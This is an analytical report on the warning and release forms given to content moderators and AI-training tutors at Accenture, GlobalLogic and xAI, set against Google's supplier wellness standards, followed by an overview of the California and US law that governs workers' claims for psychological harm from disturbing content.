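On 20 December 2019, Accenture sent its YouTube video moderators in Austin, Texas, a two-page form headed "Acknowledgement". A thick black border at the end of the form enclosed the sentence "I understand the content I will be reviewing may be disturbing". Signers then accepted that the work might affect their mental health and "could even lead to Post Traumatic Stress Disorder", according to The Verge, which obtained the document.

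xAI's warning was vaguer. "Traumatizing" tells a tutor that the work may hurt, but a moderator who has read Accenture's form and starts having nightmares also has the name of an illness to take to a doctor.

Accenture's form also listed a hotline, the human resources department and a "wellness coach" as sources of help. It stated that the coach was not a doctor and could not diagnose or treat anyone. Moderators lost access to Accenture's mental health services as soon as they quit or were fired. One former moderator told The Verge that she still had symptoms of PTSD two years after leaving.

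Signers also agreed to monitor their own mental health, because their symptoms were "primarily only apparent to me", to seek outside care if they needed it, and to tell a supervisor or human resources if the work was harming them. The form required "strict adherence" to its terms and treated failure to comply as serious misconduct, for which Accenture could dismiss its employees.

Taken literally, those terms make it misconduct for a moderator who begins to sleep badly to keep quiet because he is afraid of losing his job. But he also has reason to worry about speaking up, because the page he signed contains the line "this job is not for everyone" and doesn't promise to adjust his work if he becomes disabled. Employment lawyers told The Verge that the duty to report might illegally require workers to disclose a disability. Accenture replied that it was not asking anyone to disclose disabilities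 or medical conditions, and described the form as a general disclosure that it had given new employees for years.

Accounts differ on what happened to people who refused. Accenture said that signing was voluntary, but two employees told The Verge they had been threatened with dismissal if they didn't sign. In a fuller reply to the Financial Times, carried by Silicon Republic, the company said the document was meant for new joiners and had also gone to existing staff, but "there are no consequences for not signing the updated document". According to FBC News, Accenture was asking only new joiners to sign, and existing employees received the form as an update.

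That last version fits poorly with how Accenture gave the form to the Austin moderators, some of whom had worked there for more than a year. It used DocuSign, a service for collecting signatures. The company's other claim, that refusing had no consequences, could be true of its policy even if some managers in Austin told their teams something else. For a moderator earning $18.50 an hour, what their manager said would have mattered more. No report describes anyone losing a job for refusing.

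The timing also made people suspicious, because the form went out four days after The Verge published an investigation into PTSD at the Austin site. Accenture would not say why. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Moderators Reportedly Ordered To Sign Document* (2020), the investigation found that Accenture had promised one or two hours of graphic material a week in its hiring materials, while moderators in Austin had to review at least five hours a day. If so, the form corrected a misleading job description only after the moderators had taken the job.

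### Whose responsibility, and whose "waiver"

YouTube told Tubefilter that it had not instructed Accenture to issue the form. Facebook's moderators at Accenture sites in Warsaw, Lisbon and Dublin also received it, but Facebook said it had neither known about the form nor asked for it, according to Jacobin's *Working for Facebook Can Give You PTSD* (2020). Both companies said they required their contractors to provide psychological support, so they evidently knew that the work could be hard on people.

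Foxglove, the British nonprofit that now supports the Kenyan moderators, drew a harsher conclusion. Its *Revealed* (2020) argues that the document proves the technology firms know moderation can cause PTSD and are trying to avoid responsibility "by making workers sign release forms". The first claim is fair about Accenture. The second goes beyond the published text, where none of the signer's promises concerns legal claims. Still, Accenture gave critics some reason for suspicion by refusing to tell The Verge whether it would use the signatures as a defence in lawsuits.

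Jacobin calls Accenture's form a "waiver", although its heading was "Acknowledgement" and its best-known lines acknowledge a risk. The Post also called xAI's form a waiver. Journalists seem to use the word whenever an employer has people sign something about a danger, so it is poor evidence that xAI's staff gave anything up.

### The waiver that Rachael Sawyer didn't sign

Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, joined GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, in March 2024 after a recruiter contacted her about a job as a "writing analyst". She rated answers from Google's AI products. At first she mostly checked summaries of meeting notes and chats, and only occasionally flagged violent or sexually explicit material produced by Google's chatbot, Gemini. Over time, flagging such material became her whole job.

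Fraizer writes that Sawyer "at one point" received the waiver about risks to her mental health and decided not to sign it, and that GlobalLogic seems not to have pursued the matter. Fraizer doesn't quote the waiver, so it is unclear whether it named PTSD, listed any support or mentioned legal claims.

Sawyer's later account seems at first to contradict this. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces Varsha Bansal's Guardian investigation from that September, in which Sawyer says she was "never asked to sign any consent forms during onboarding" and had no warning of what the job involved.

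The two accounts fit together if the waiver came after she had started. Her statement to Bansal is only about onboarding, and Fraizer's article appeared on 28 May 2025, so GlobalLogic must have given her the waiver in the roughly 14 months between. It may have done so as her work shifted towards explicit material, though neither article reports this, and GlobalLogic declined to comment for either. It seems less likely that she received the waiver on her first day and doesn't think of it as a consent form, because a document about danger to her mental health would have been a warning, and she says she had none.

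Sawyer was still working for GlobalLogic when Bansal interviewed her, so she had kept her job for at least three months after Fraizer reported her refusal. This is the clearest known case of someone declining such a form without losing their job. It is only one case, though, and in February 2025 GlobalLogic had fired Ricardo Levario, a prominent union organiser, a few hours after its head of human resources answered his whistleblower complaint.

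Refusing to sign the form did not spare her any of the material. She said she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, that the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks, and that her employer gave her no mental health support. A worker who finds the work unbearable needs to be able to refuse the tasks themselves, which matters much more than being able to refuse the form.

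Google replied to Fraizer that "these individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Alphabet is Google's parent company) and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. xAI could not say the same about its tutors because it employed them directly.

### Looser rules at Google

The rules for GlobalLogic's raters also changed while Sawyer was there. In April 2025 the company gave them new guidelines, which Bansal saw. Hate speech, violence or sexually explicit material in a chatbot's answer no longer counted as a safety violation if the chatbot was only repeating what the user had written. Sawyer said the model could replicate pornographic material a user had entered but could not generate its own. Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added an exception to its rules on prohibited uses for cases where substantial benefits to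 the public, such as in art or education, outweigh the harm.

Around the time xAI was dropping its instruction to skip sexual material, a contractor for a much more cautious company was also relaxing its rules. A chatbot that may not repeat a user's words can't easily edit a sex scene in a novel, so a company might loosen such a rule without any plan to sell erotica. xAI's change went further, at least for the worker who learned that it was fine to label AI-made nudes. But a looser rule for labellers doesn't by itself show that a company is planning a sexual product.

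Workers for Google's contractors have also come to see explicit content in different ways. Jay Buchanan, who rated content for Google through the contractor Appen-RaterLabs, had "opted in" to seeing pornography, violence and other upsetting material, according to USC StorySpace's *The troubling reality of content moderation*. In a statement published by the Alphabet Workers Union, contract writers describe an experience closer to Sawyer's. They say half their team had to immediately drop its usual work to help train Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, and some members encountered explicit or offensive content without the training or mental health support that moderators are supposed to get.

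An opt-in system protects workers better than a warning does, because workers see sexual content only if they choose to. xAI could have used one for its adult projects, though this would have been harder for general labelling.

### What Google expects of its suppliers

Google's Wellness Standards for Sensitive Content Moderation set out how contractors should treat people who review graphic, violent, sexual or "egregious" material for its products. Job descriptions should state that the role involves such material, and interviewers should give candidates examples of what they would see. New moderators then receive training on how to cope with the work and ask for a different placement.

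The standards also call for a signature, but for a different purpose from Accenture's or xAI's. Contractors should have every moderator sign a statement that they understand what support is available and how to move to other work. If a contractor later refuses to move a moderator, the signed statement is evidence in the moderator's favour, because it shows that the company told them they could ask.

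The practical terms are fairly specific:

- Moderators should spend no more than five hours a day on sensitive material and still receive pay for the whole shift, and any overtime should be voluntary.
- A licensed clinician should offer confidential counselling during every shift, in sessions of at least 45 minutes.
- The contractor should respond to a request to opt out within one business day, and opting out should not affect pay, performance ratings or job opportunities.
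- Support should continue for at least six months after a moderator leaves.

The last item would fill the gap that Accenture's former moderators described. The five-hour limit may be older than the others, since YouTube told Tubefilter in January 2020 that its contractors already had to observe it, along with breaks, healthcare and group counselling. Yet The Verge had just reported that moderators in Austin were working through their breaks to keep up with the queue. Google's standards are therefore better evidence of what a large company considers proper than of what moderators get.

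It is also uncertain how far Google's standards bind anyone. Nearly every item uses the word "should", and contractors remain "solely responsible" for carrying them out. On another page, Google said more firmly that by 2023 contractors specialising in sensitive moderation "must, at minimum" follow the standards. Both texts date from April 2024 or earlier. By August 2026 Google had reworded the second page, under the title *Our approach to working with suppliers and staffing partners around the world*. No newer version of the standards has been found, so it is unclear whether they still apply in this form.

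BTW Media reports that Google scrapped a 2019 policy that required its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and offer health insurance. Google still expects suppliers to give each worker a written agreement describing the nature of the work, according to an August 2026 copy of its Supplier Code of Conduct. The code's list of workplace hazards includes chemicals and falls but no psychological hazards, though the list is not meant to be complete.

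If the standards had covered Sawyer, GlobalLogic would have fallen short of them in several ways. By her account, neither her job title nor the job description mentioned moderation, she had no warning when she started, and she got no mental health support. GlobalLogic may have thought the standards didn't cover her, because it had hired her as a rater and was not mainly a moderation company. Under the standards, contractors decide whether to extend them to non-moderators who might sometimes see sensitive material. A worker whose job gradually turns into moderation can therefore easily be left uncovered.

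xAI's tutors were in a similar position, with a general title and occasional explicit material that for some became routine. Google's rules never applied to them, but they show what xAI could have offered along with its form. The personnel note about asking job candidates whether they were comfortable with explicit material resembles Google's rule on interviews. The job advertisements, which did not mention such material, would have failed the rule on job descriptions.

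Unions want more than these standards provide. The standards give moderators anonymous surveys, and the Supplier Code allows them to join a union where local law does. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, which proposes protocols for safe moderation, recommends that employers also give unions access to workers and bargain with the unions they recognise. Such a rule could have helped Sawyer's colleagues at GlobalLogic, which banned the use of its social channels during working hours two weeks after union members sent round a survey on pay and conditions.

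### Project Skippy

LatestLY, retelling the Wall Street Journal's report, links xAI's licence to use tutors' faces and voices to Project Skippy, the confidential effort to record staff for Grok's animated characters. Lily Lim, an xAI lawyer, explained the plan to the staff in April 2025.

The licence was broad. "Perpetual" and "worldwide" mean that it never expires and applies everywhere. Because it is "sub-licensable", xAI can pass the permission on to other companies, and because it is "royalty-free", xAI owes the tutor nothing for each use. Only "non-exclusive" benefits the tutor, who can still let others use the same face. A tutor who spent an afternoon recording in April and lost his job in September could therefore find another company using his face for a cartoon character in 2040, and he would have no right to a fee.

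Some tutors feared that xAI might sell their images to other companies or that their faces might turn up in deepfake videos, according to LatestLY. The first fear follows from the word "sub-licensable", although nobody has reported that xAI passed the recordings on. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* reports that, after xAI released Ani, some contributors were also put off by how sexualised the character was. They had signed about three months before they could see what xAI was making.

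*xAI used employee biometric data to train Elon Musk's AI girlfriend* calls the papers "release forms". "Release" here has the meaning photographers give it, a person's agreement to let someone publish their picture. It doesn't mean that the tutors gave up the right to sue over an injury. But of all these documents, Project Skippy's form is the only one whose published wording clearly gives the company something that belonged to the worker.

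Reports disagree about whether tutors could decline. LatestLY writes that xAI "asked" them to sign, while the article about "release forms" says the company instructed them to, and both rely on the same Wall Street Journal report. The April meeting did not settle the question. According to Gizmodo, xAI's notice a week later called recordings and similar data "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission". But documents obtained by Business Insider show that some people approached for Skippy opted out.

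Those who opted out may have done so before the notice arrived. The notice may also have been less sweeping than it sounds, since the lines Gizmodo quotes require tutors to help gather data but don't mention Skippy or the licence. A tutor might have met that requirement by recording audio for some other project. But a tutor who read the notice a week after the meeting would probably have concluded that refusing was risky. xAI replied to a request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies", without saying what it considered untrue.

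xAI's general job advertisement mentioned such recordings but not sexual or violent material. The advertisement is undated and may be later than both forms, but on its evidence the company was more open with applicants about the recordings than about the content that it would describe to staff as traumatizing.

### The documents side by side

xAI's warning was not unusual. Accenture had named a specific illness more than five years earlier, and GlobalLogic's waiver covered similar ground at around the same time as xAI's. Both contractors were giving such papers to people whose job was to keep violent and sexual material away from the public, so former xAI employees could not have learned much about Grok's future from the wording alone.

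A promise to do the work is harder to find in the other documents. In the published parts of Accenture's form, workers promise to look after themselves and report problems. Under Google's standards, workers confirm that they know how to leave. If the Post's word "pledge" is right, xAI had its staff promise to work with the material. Siddiqui and colleagues also write that the tutors' jobs "would require" exposure to it. This suggests that refusing was not meant to be easy, though the wording is again the reporters' and not the form's.

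These comparisons come from a narrow group of employers. Accenture's moderators in Austin and GlobalLogic's raters both worked on Google products. Reporters mostly learn about such forms when workers are unhappy with them, so a company that gives a careful warning and good counselling is less likely to make the news. xAI is also unusually hard to compare with other companies because it publishes so little about how it works. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that tracks what AI developers disclose, records that the company provided no information about how it acquires its training data.

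| Document | Named risk | Support | Right to refuse | Rights given up | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's exposure form, spring 2025 | Trauma and psychological stress from sexual, violent and other disturbing content | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the published words include none | Sent to existing staff; unknown whether recruits saw it before starting |
| Accenture's acknowledgement, December 2019 | PTSD | Hotline, wellness coach and human resources; ended when the worker left | Voluntary according to Accenture; two workers reported threats of dismissal | None in the published words | Reached some moderators after more than a year in the job |
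| GlobalLogic's waiver, between March 2024 and May 2025 | Danger to mental health | Unknown in the waiver; Sawyer says she had none | Sawyer refused to sign and kept her job, but also kept the same work | Unknown | After Sawyer had started |
| Google's supplier standards, copy of April 2024 | Job description must identify sensitive material | Counselling, paid breaks, a five-hour daily limit, and six months' help after leaving | Workers can opt out of the material without penalty | None | Disclosure before hiring; signature during onboarding |
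| xAI's Project Skippy form, early 2025 | None reported | None reported | Disputed; some opted out, but xAI later called providing such data a job requirement | Permanent, transferable permission to use the worker's face and voice without royalties | Given to existing staff about three months before Ani's release |

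## What a signature changes in law

An employee in California who signs an exposure form gives up very little. Statutes set most of what an employer owes to staff whose work makes them ill, and the employer and worker cannot agree to less. The signature matters mainly as evidence that the worker had heard about the danger and that the employer knew of it. California law is the natural starting point for xAI's form because the company had its headquarters there, but tutors could work from home in other states, and the law of the state where people work usually covers illnesses caused by that work.

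### The duty to keep work safe

Section 5(a)(1) of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep work free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or "serious physical harm", regardless of what their staff have signed. An inspector has to prove that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard. A signed form may help the inspector do so, because an employer that has called its own material "traumatizing" would struggle to deny recognising the hazard.

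The word "physical" does not easily cover nightmares, and OSHA, the agency that enforces the Act, has no standard for disturbing content. Since 2000 OSHA has had a policy of not inspecting home offices or holding employers liable for them, which leaves out many tutors. California enforces its own safety law, and section 6400 of its Labor Code is broader, requiring a "safe and healthful" workplace. A tutor can complain to the agencies under these laws, but the federal Act does not allow her to sue her employer for damages.

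### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for injuries at work without anyone having to prove fault. If the paint shop worker's lungs fail, the insurer pays for her treatment and about two-thirds of her wages while she can't work. In return, she can't sue the shop for negligence or get anything for pain and suffering. Sections 3600 and 3602 of the Labor Code set out the two sides of this bargain.

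Before workers' compensation laws existed, an employer could often defeat an injured worker's claim by showing that she had known of the danger and kept working. A signed warning would have been excellent proof that she knew. Under workers' compensation, the warning hardly matters, because the insurer owes the money whether or not she knew.

A tutor also cannot sign away her right to workers' compensation. Under section 5000, no contract can exempt an employer from paying compensation, and under section 5001, a state board or judge must approve even a settlement made after the injury. If the unpublished part of xAI's form contained a release, it would not affect a tutor's claim for compensation.

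The bar on lawsuits has a few exceptions, such as when an employer makes an injury worse by hiding it and its connection with the work. The bar also doesn't apply to claims for discrimination and harassment. In *City of Moorpark v. Superior Court* (1998), for example, California's highest court let a worker sue for disability discrimination although workers' compensation also covered her injury.

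### California's threshold for psychiatric injury

In California, it is harder to get workers' compensation for a psychiatric injury than for a broken wrist. For most injuries, work need only be one contributing cause, as the state's Workers' Compensation Appeals Board noted in *Collins v. AC Transit* (2021). A psychiatric injury must be diagnosed under an accepted manual, and events at work must be "predominant as to all causes combined", a test the Court of Appeal considered in *Sonoma State Univ. v. WCAB* (2006). The state's courts now read "predominant" as more than 50 percent, as one side argued they should in *Department of Corrections v. Workers' Comp. Appeals Bd* (1999).

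A doctor therefore has to estimate what percentage of an illness each cause accounts for, and insurers look hard for causes other than work. According to Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, insurers may examine a claimant's family troubles, debts, drug use and history of mental illness.

The threshold drops to between 35 and 40 percent for victims of a violent act and people who had "direct exposure to a significant violent act". A bank teller who sees a robber shoot a colleague clearly qualifies. A tutor who hears a recording of a rape might argue that the violence was real and that she had to listen to all of it. The insurer would reply that a recording is not direct exposure, and the wording seems to favour the insurer.

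The length of a tutor's contract could matter even more. Under California's *Section 3208.3*, a worker gets nothing for a psychiatric injury unless she has worked for the employer for at least six months in total, with an exception for sudden and extraordinary events. xAI advertised its tutor jobs as lasting about six months. If two tutors developed the same illness from the same recordings, one whose contract ended a week short of six months would get nothing. She probably couldn't sue for negligence instead, because the bar on lawsuits can apply even when the insurer owes nothing.

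Layoffs add further obstacles. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide to the state's employment law, explains that compensation is not payable if a lawful, good-faith personnel decision was a substantial cause of the illness, which again means at least 35 to 40 percent. The employer has to prove this. Under subdivision (e) of section 3208.3, a worker who files a claim only after being told she is losing her job generally needs further evidence, such as treatment records from before the notice or proof that her employer already knew she was ill. This rule could hurt the tutors whom xAI laid off in September 2025, especially any who had kept quiet about their symptoms in the hope of a renewal. The exposure form wouldn't provide that proof, because it shows that xAI knew of the risk, not that it knew a particular tutor was ill.

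### What a worker can sign away

Outside workers' compensation, people in California can give up some claims in advance. A gym, for example, can often enforce a member's promise not to sue over a slip. But section 1668 of the Civil Code makes a contract unenforceable if it aims to excuse someone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law. If a manager played recordings of sexual violence to a tutor to make her quit, a form she had signed could not protect him.

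Under section 12964.5 of the Government Code, employers also can't require workers to release harassment or discrimination claims as a condition of keeping their jobs.

An arbitration clause may harm a worker more than any of this. A worker who signs one agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, often without the option of joining other workers in a class action. American courts usually enforce such clauses, though since 2022 a federal law has let people who allege sexual harassment ignore them. Nobody has reported whether xAI's exposure form or the tutors' contracts contained one.

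### Disclosing a mental illness

Some employers also ask staff to report their own symptoms, as Accenture did with its moderators. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits such requests. An employer may not ask an employee whether she has a disability, or how severe it is, unless the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity (42 U.S.C. § 12112(d)(4)). California's Fair Employment and Housing Act has a similar rule.

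If a tutor's output falls from forty recordings a day to five and she tells her manager she can't sleep, the company has grounds to ask whether she is well enough to continue. It has much weaker grounds for requiring every tutor to report bad dreams, but it may always tell tutors where to get help.

Before offering someone a job, an employer may describe the work and ask whether the candidate can do it, but may not ask about psychiatric history, such as whether the candidate has ever had PTSD. The note telling xAI's staff to ask candidates whether they were comfortable with explicit material seems lawful, since people may object to pornography for reasons unrelated to health.

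Once a worker is ill and says so, both laws require the employer to look for a reasonable change to her job, unless this would cause undue hardship. Her earlier statement that she was willing to hear disturbing material doesn't cancel that duty. xAI might argue that such material was an essential part of the job and cite the form as proof. That argument would be stronger against someone hired for an adult project than against a general tutor, whom xAI could move to other work, such as bedtime stories.

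### When sexual material becomes harassment

A tutor who works with pornography all day might also consider suing for sexual harassment. The nearest Californian precedent is *Lyle v. Warner Bros* (2006), a California Supreme Court case about Amaani Lyle, an assistant on the television comedy *Friends*. She sat in the writers' room and transcribed jokes that might be useful for scripts. At her interview, two producers had told her that the writers joked and talked about sex, and she had said this didn't make her uncomfortable. The production fired her after four months because of problems with her typing and transcription. She then sued, describing writers who boasted about oral sex, pretended to masturbate and drew on pictures of cheerleaders.

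Lyle lost her case. To win, she had to show that the conduct was unwelcome, that it happened because of sex, and that it was severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive workplace. The court found that most of the talk was not aimed at her or at other women. Both men and women heard it, and women writers also told stories about their own sex lives. Some remarks about two of the show's actresses may have targeted them as women, but the actresses weren't there, and Lyle had not shown that such remarks were pervasive in her workplace.

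The court gave heavy weight to the nature of the work. It contrasted the *Friends* writers with the staff of a costume workshop in an earlier federal case, where men talked about sex every day and demonstrated sexual positions on a mannequin in front of the only woman there. Nobody needed to do that to make costumes, whereas the writers' sexual talk was at least sometimes part of producing material for the show.

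California's legislature has since limited this reasoning. Under section 12923 of the Government Code, in force since 2019, courts may consider the nature of a workplace only when engaging in or witnessing sexual conduct or talk is "integral" to the job. Transcribing explicit audio meets that test more easily than some of the writers' behavior would, since a tutor can't transcribe a recording without hearing it.

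In some ways xAI would have a better defence than Warner Bros. The people on the recordings were talking to a chatbot and mostly didn't know that tutors existed, so a tutor would struggle to show that they were aiming at her. Lyle's job, like the audio tutors', was to listen to sexual talk and write down what was useful. But Lyle heard about this before she accepted the job, whereas xAI sent its form to people who already worked there. The jokes Lyle heard were also intermittent, while a tutor on Project Rabbit might have listened to sexual recordings, some of them violent, for most of a shift.

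That last difference might matter under federal law. In *Sharp v. S&S Activewear* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states let warehouse workers sue over loud music with lyrics that degraded women and described violence against them. It held that the music did not have to target anyone, and that the employer could not escape liability just because men were offended too. Because a tutor's work, unlike packing T-shirts, can require exposure to sexual content, she would have to show that xAI exposed her to more than the task required, or treated women differently from men.

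A manager might send the explicit queue mainly to women, or colleagues might play the worst clips in a video meeting for a laugh. A tutor who had signed the exposure form could still sue over either, because she had agreed at most to do the work. The form would help xAI mainly against a complaint about the assigned recordings themselves.

### Why contractors can sue

xAI's tutors were employees, so they had workers' compensation and, for the most part, could not sue xAI for negligence. Much of the litigation over disturbing content has come from people in a different position.

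The largest early settlement involved Facebook. Selena Scola, a moderator in California employed by a staffing contractor, sued the company in 2018, saying the work had given her PTSD. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing, in a settlement covering more than 10,000 current and former moderators in four states. Each was to get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could get more. Facebook also agreed to change the moderators' tools, such as by muting videos by default. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Facebook had been negligent.

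The similar case of *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2023), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned two moderators who reviewed TikTok videos for outside contractors in Tennessee and Nevada. California law normally protects a company from suits by its contractors' staff, but it makes an exception if the company kept control over the work and used that control in a way that contributed to the injury. The moderators alleged that TikTok made them use its own software, set punishing quotas in it, and did not blur pictures or mute sound. The judge, who had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, let the negligence claim go ahead. He also rejected TikTok's argument that the exception covered only physical injuries.

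One allegation was that TikTok had promised moderators they could avoid child pornography by choosing certain queues, but the software kept putting graphic videos in the wrong ones. The judge held that a company that promises a safety measure and then carelessly fails to deliver it can be liable for the harm. A company should respond to this ruling by checking that its queues work. But the ruling also creates a bad incentive, because a cautious lawyer might conclude that a form listing risks is safer for the company if it doesn't also promise help.

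The ruling also shows how much location matters. Courthouse News' *Judge advances TikTok moderators' suit over harm from disturbing content* reports that the judge dismissed a second claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, because the moderators had worked outside the state. They were not eligible for California workers' compensation either. California's negligence rules applied only because neither side had asked for another state's. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page for potential clients, suggests that people outside California may have claims against a company headquartered there. That may be true, but a remote tutor in Nevada, for example, could not be sure of having one.

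### *Schuster v. Scale AI*

The case closest to xAI's work is *Schuster v. Scale AI*, which Clarkson filed in the same federal court on 17 January 2025. *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) lists the defendants as Scale AI, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier AI. The workers say the companies didn't properly disclose how disturbing the work was, ignored requests for support and retaliated against people who complained. They are suing for negligence and under the Unfair Competition Law. According to Workforce Bulletin, some say they had to keep conversations going for hours with an AI model that generated follow-up questions about scenarios involving suicide or child sexual assault. They allege PTSD, depression, anxiety and moral injury.

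These workers' contracts classed them as independent contractors, so workers' compensation law did not obviously bar them from suing. An xAI tutor's claim on the same facts would normally have gone to an insurer. A form like xAI's would also have helped Scale more than it helps xAI, because the workers mainly complain that nobody warned them, and a court can reduce damages if someone knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

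Scale has disputed the claims, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a 2026 article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The article mentions no ruling or settlement in the exposure case. The allegations therefore show what lawyers think they can argue, but not yet whether a court will accept those arguments.

The $12.5 million in the article's title is the settlement in a different case about wages, *McKinney v. Scale AI*. Steve McKinney sued in December 2024, saying that Scale underpaid its workers by wrongly treating them as contractors. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that he also complained of having too little time to write responses to questions about self-harm and violence, which may be one reason people confuse the two suits. The settlement includes no compensation for trauma and covers people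 who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. A state court has given it preliminary approval, and Scale denied liability.

The wage case creates a problem for workers in the exposure case. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that she is free from its control, that her work falls outside its usual business, and that she has an independent business of her own. A company that sells labelled data would find it hard to prove the second about its labellers. But if Scale's workers were employees, Scale might argue that workers' compensation was their only remedy. That argument would fail if Scale never insured them, because section 3706 of the Labor Code prevents an uninsured employer from using workers' compensation to block its workers' lawsuits.

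### One tutor's claims

The published accounts of xAI's form and its tutors' work don't mention any tutor bringing a legal claim over exposure. Such a claim could have gone unreported, because workers' compensation claims go first to an insurer and rarely make the news.

Suppose a tutor in Fresno signs xAI's form and transcribes explicit audio for eight months, including recordings of sexual violence. A psychiatrist then diagnoses her with PTSD. She has the six months of employment and the diagnosis that a compensation claim requires, so her claim depends mostly on how much other things in her life contributed to the PTSD.

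| Share from the recordings | Share from a layoff | Share from other causes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | Compensation |
| 45% | 0% | 55% | Nothing, unless the recordings count as direct exposure to a significant violent act |
| 55% | 40% | 5% | Nothing, if xAI proves that the layoff was lawful and in good faith |

The signature does not change these percentages, but it could affect how long she has to claim. The one-year limit for an illness that builds up gradually starts when the illness has disabled her and she knows, or should know, that work caused it. xAI's insurer could argue that she should have known at once, because she had signed a warning that the work might traumatise her. She could reply that a general warning is not a diagnosis, and she would probably have the better argument if she had not seen a doctor until later.

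She could also use the form herself. Under section 4553 of the Labor Code, an employer whose "serious and willful misconduct" caused an injury owes 50% more compensation. She would have to prove that xAI knew serious injury was likely and deliberately did nothing to prevent it. An employer's knowledge is often hard to prove, but she has a document in which xAI used the word "traumatizing". The company would answer that it said only that the work "might" be traumatizing, and that warning her was itself a precaution. The result would probably depend on what else xAI did. She would almost certainly lose if it offered counselling and let her change tasks, but if it only collected signatures, the form might be her best evidence.

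A worker's negligence suit against xAI would almost certainly fail. One of the few ways around the bar on such suits is to claim that the company hid the connection between her work and her illness, and the form would make that harder because it describes the connection in writing. She would keep her right to ask for different work and her right under section 132a not to lose her job for claiming compensation. She could sue for harassment only if something happened beyond the recordings she had to transcribe.

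The answers could be different if she lived in another state. Florida workers' compensation generally doesn't cover a mental injury without a physical one, so the same tutor in Tampa would probably get nothing. Texas lets private employers opt out of workers' compensation. Employees of companies that do so can sue for negligence, and section 406.033 of the Texas Labor Code voids any promise not to sue that an employee made before she was hurt.
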